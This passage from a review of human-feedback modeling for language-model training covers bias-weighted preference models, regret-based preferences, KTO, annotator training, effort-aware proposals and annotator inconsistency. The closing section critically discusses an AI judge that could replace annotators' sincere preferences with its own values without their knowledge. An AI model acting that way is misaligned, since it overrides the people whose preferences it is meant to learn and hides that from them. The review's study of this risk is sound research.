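Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A sound choice with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and a biased one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The sound choice has about 20 times the weight, so it easily outweighs three biased ones. It would still narrowly outweigh them if the scores were 0.36 and 0.44.

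Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices. They took about 29,000 questions designed to elicit 29 biases. For each question, they kept the most biased answer and the one that was least biased according to the dataset's own measure, which they counted as right. They then generated three choices of the biased answer for every choice of the right one. A language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training on these choices with the adjusted β, and about 1.7% after training on them with a fixed β. With equal numbers of right and biased choices, the model was right 82.7% of the time with the adjusted β and 47.9% with a fixed one. With five biased choices for every right one, the figures were 53.5% and 1.8%.

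The improvement depended on how accurate the judge was. Overall, the judge rated the biased answer as more biased than the right one in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 biases where it was more than 85% accurate, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was little better than chance, the improvement was at most one point. The improvement also depended on known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias to find the types that the judge scored backward, and reversed its scores for those.

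In this experiment, the simulated people favored the wrong answer to every question, so the information about which answer was right came almost entirely from the judge. Horter and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so we can't tell how much the simulated people's choices contributed.

The judge has to assess the choice, not just the question. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the trained model was right 54.6% of the time when β depended on the choice and 9.4% when it depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. This fits the calculation above, in which the majority's answer is still favored if every choice about Linda gets the same lower β.

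Setting β to zero ignores a biased choice, whereas a negative β counts it as evidence for the other answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each annotator a β between −1 and 1 and infers it together with the rewards. However, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out about a similar model, reversing the sign of every reward and every annotator's β fits the choices equally well, which is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. We could choose between the two solutions by assuming that most annotators are reliable, but we would choose the wrong one if three in four shared a bias.

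### Judging decisions instead of results

A different human model may be needed when annotators compare recordings of behavior with several steps. The usual model assumes that they prefer the recording with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the one with less regret, which they define for predictable environments as

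regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the best total reward still available from a state. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One recording shows two steps toward the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each recording sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first.

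Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had learned what a delivery van would earn or lose on each part of a map. They scored the predictions by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice, so lower is better. The regret model scored 0.57 and the usual model 0.62, while guessing scores 0.69. The difference is modest, but the regret model also led to better inferred rewards. It produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few choices to learn from, though both models did well with many. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the choices specifically to help the usual model, and without those choices it did worse than driving at random.

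This is unusually direct evidence that a better human model can improve the inferred goal, because real people made the choices and the researchers knew the true reward. The regret model did better partly because it can distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1, which is impossible when comparing only total reward over recordings of equal length. The two rewards make different moves optimal, since a van that received +1 per step would do best never to arrive. The regret model assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is less likely in tasks they know little about.

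For most feedback on language models, the choice between these two models makes no difference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that they agree when both recordings start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The models can disagree when an annotator compares recordings of an AI agent partway through a long task. Of two half-finished programs, the annotator may prefer the one that passes fewer tests because the other relies on a shortcut that somebody will have to remove. An observer who assumed that the annotator was comparing summed reward might conclude that the annotator doesn't care about passing tests.

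### Losses that weigh more than gains

People also tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles, a typical person values a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 · z^0.88. A gain of about $25 therefore makes up for a loss of $10.

Ethayarajh and colleagues based a training method, KTO, on this theory. Annotators mark single answers as good or bad, and KTO trains the language model directly on these labels, without a separate reward model. One model scored 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems when trained with KTO, compared with 40.0% when trained with a popular method that uses pairs of answers.

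These results don't show that annotators are loss-averse. KTO replaces the original formula with a smoother curve and by default gives good and bad answers equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones generally worked best, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles over money.

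*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later added another idea from prospect theory, that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. The researchers assumed that this distortion has the same shape for text as for money. Their changes also helped with mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answer and human perception should hardly matter. This suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from how the formulas affect training rather than from a more accurate model of people.

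KTO trains the language model to produce what people, with their biases, will perceive as valuable, whereas some other methods try to remove a bias. When annotators contradict each other, KTO's default version favors the majority, so it would push a model toward the popular answer about Linda.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery task to test three ways of doing this. They showed people each recording's summed reward or regret, trained them to work it out, or only reworded the question. In the reworded version, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage answers based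 on regret. The table compares each group with people who received none of these interventions.

| Change | Intended basis for answers | Did answers fit the intended model better? | Did the inferred reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | Yes | No, it was worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
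| Training on a different task | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people is practical, but those who learned to calculate regret on one task did not do so on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them out. Rewording the question is the easiest option and had the smallest effect on the answers.

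The training and rewording groups had only nine or ten people each, and the researchers judged the improvement in the reward by eye from graphs. Even so, the third result in the table suggests that getting people to match a model is of little use if the model leaves out information needed to infer their goal. Training made people's answers fit the summed-reward model better, but the inferred reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because the reward can't be identified using that model.

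### Proposals that people can evaluate

An annotator may also reject a good answer because it is too hard to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a person who accepts or rejects changes that an AI assistant suggests to a design or a program:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (ΔV − ρ · g(d))))

ΔV is how much the change would improve the result in the person's judgment, and d is the size of the change. The function g converts size into the effort of checking, ρ is how much that effort discourages the person, and κ has the same role as β.

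Suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d². An assistant suggests rewriting a program, a change of size 3 that is worth 4 units to the programmer. The penalty for effort is 4.5, so she accepts such rewrites only 38% of the time. An observer who left out the effort would infer that the rewrite makes the program worse by half a unit. If the assistant splits the rewrite into three changes of size 1, each worth a third of the total, she will accept each one about 70% of the time.

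Rejections can also help the assistant learn. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the assistant learns most about ρ from proposing a change that the person will probably reject. A tiny change reveals little because checking it takes almost no effort, and a huge one reveals little because the person will almost certainly reject it. In one of their examples, the most informative proposal has about a 17% chance of being accepted, so an assistant designed only to get its next proposal accepted would never make it.

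Their planner did better than simpler ones on simulated tasks where the effort of checking was the main obstacle, but they did not test it on people. The size of an output is also only a rough guide to how hard it is to check. For example, a programmer may find one changed line in a security check harder to assess than a hundred new lines of documentation.

### What real annotators show

Horter and colleagues' method has yet to be tested on real annotators' choices, but other work has examined such data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for annotators who responded inconsistently in two datasets of human feedback. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators' responses had been purely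 random, leaving them out should have had little effect on the average verdict.

Some of these annotators may have had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues cite surveys in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no settled opinion. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone forced to choose between answers they cannot compare may choose differently each time, and so look irrational without having made a mistake. The Boltzmann model would treat both kinds of people as having a weak preference or a low β.

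The study by Ghafouri and colleagues shows that it matters whose answers developers use. It doesn't show that the answers they keep are closer to the truth, since nobody knows the right ratings. Consistency checks also can't reveal a bias that raters share, because someone who gets the Linda question wrong every time is consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators' working conditions shift their choices, which would help explain some errors that consistency checks miss.

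Developers mostly deal with these problems by changing the data rather than the human model. Horter and colleagues say that β is still typically a constant. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers usually train the reward model to predict the majority's choice, and they remove or give less weight to comparisons on which annotators disagree. For the Linda question, where only one choice in four is sound, this would discard the sound one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends remedies for particular errors, such as controlling for length when people favor longer answers, and using experts and fact-checking when people favor confident but false ones. These are general accounts, and individual developers may do more.

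Some training now avoids the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and automatic answer checks as alternatives to human choices. If a program can check a proof, scoring it doesn't require a model of human error. This leaves human feedback for questions such as what is harmful or tactful, where Ghafouri and colleagues think people are least likely to have stable opinions.

### Overruling what people said

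A system that lowers β for suspect choices can act against most people's stated preferences. When three annotators prefer one answer and a fourth prefers another, the trained model may give the fourth person's answer because an AI judge rated the other three choices as less reliable. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that the mental shortcuts behind such choices help people who are short of time, but a language model needs them less, and people may accept its biased answers without question.

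The reply is convincing for the Linda question, because anyone can confirm the right answer by logic. It is weaker for choices that depend on taste. An annotator who prefers cautious financial advice may be overreacting to a possible loss, or may value peace of mind more than a larger pension. Psychologists have shown that people are often loss-averse, but we can't infer from that which description fits this annotator.

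The experiments don't show how often the judge would mistake a sincere preference for a bias. Every question in both datasets was designed to elicit a bias and had an answer that counted as right, whereas ordinary feedback includes many sincere preferences with no right answer. If the judge flagged some of these as biased, it would replace the annotators' values with its own without their knowledge.

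Developers could reduce this risk by using the judge to decide which choices to ask about again. They could show the annotator the suspected error and keep whatever the annotator then chose. Annotators will probably change their answer when reminded that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but they can confirm a choice that reflects a sincere preference for cautious advice.
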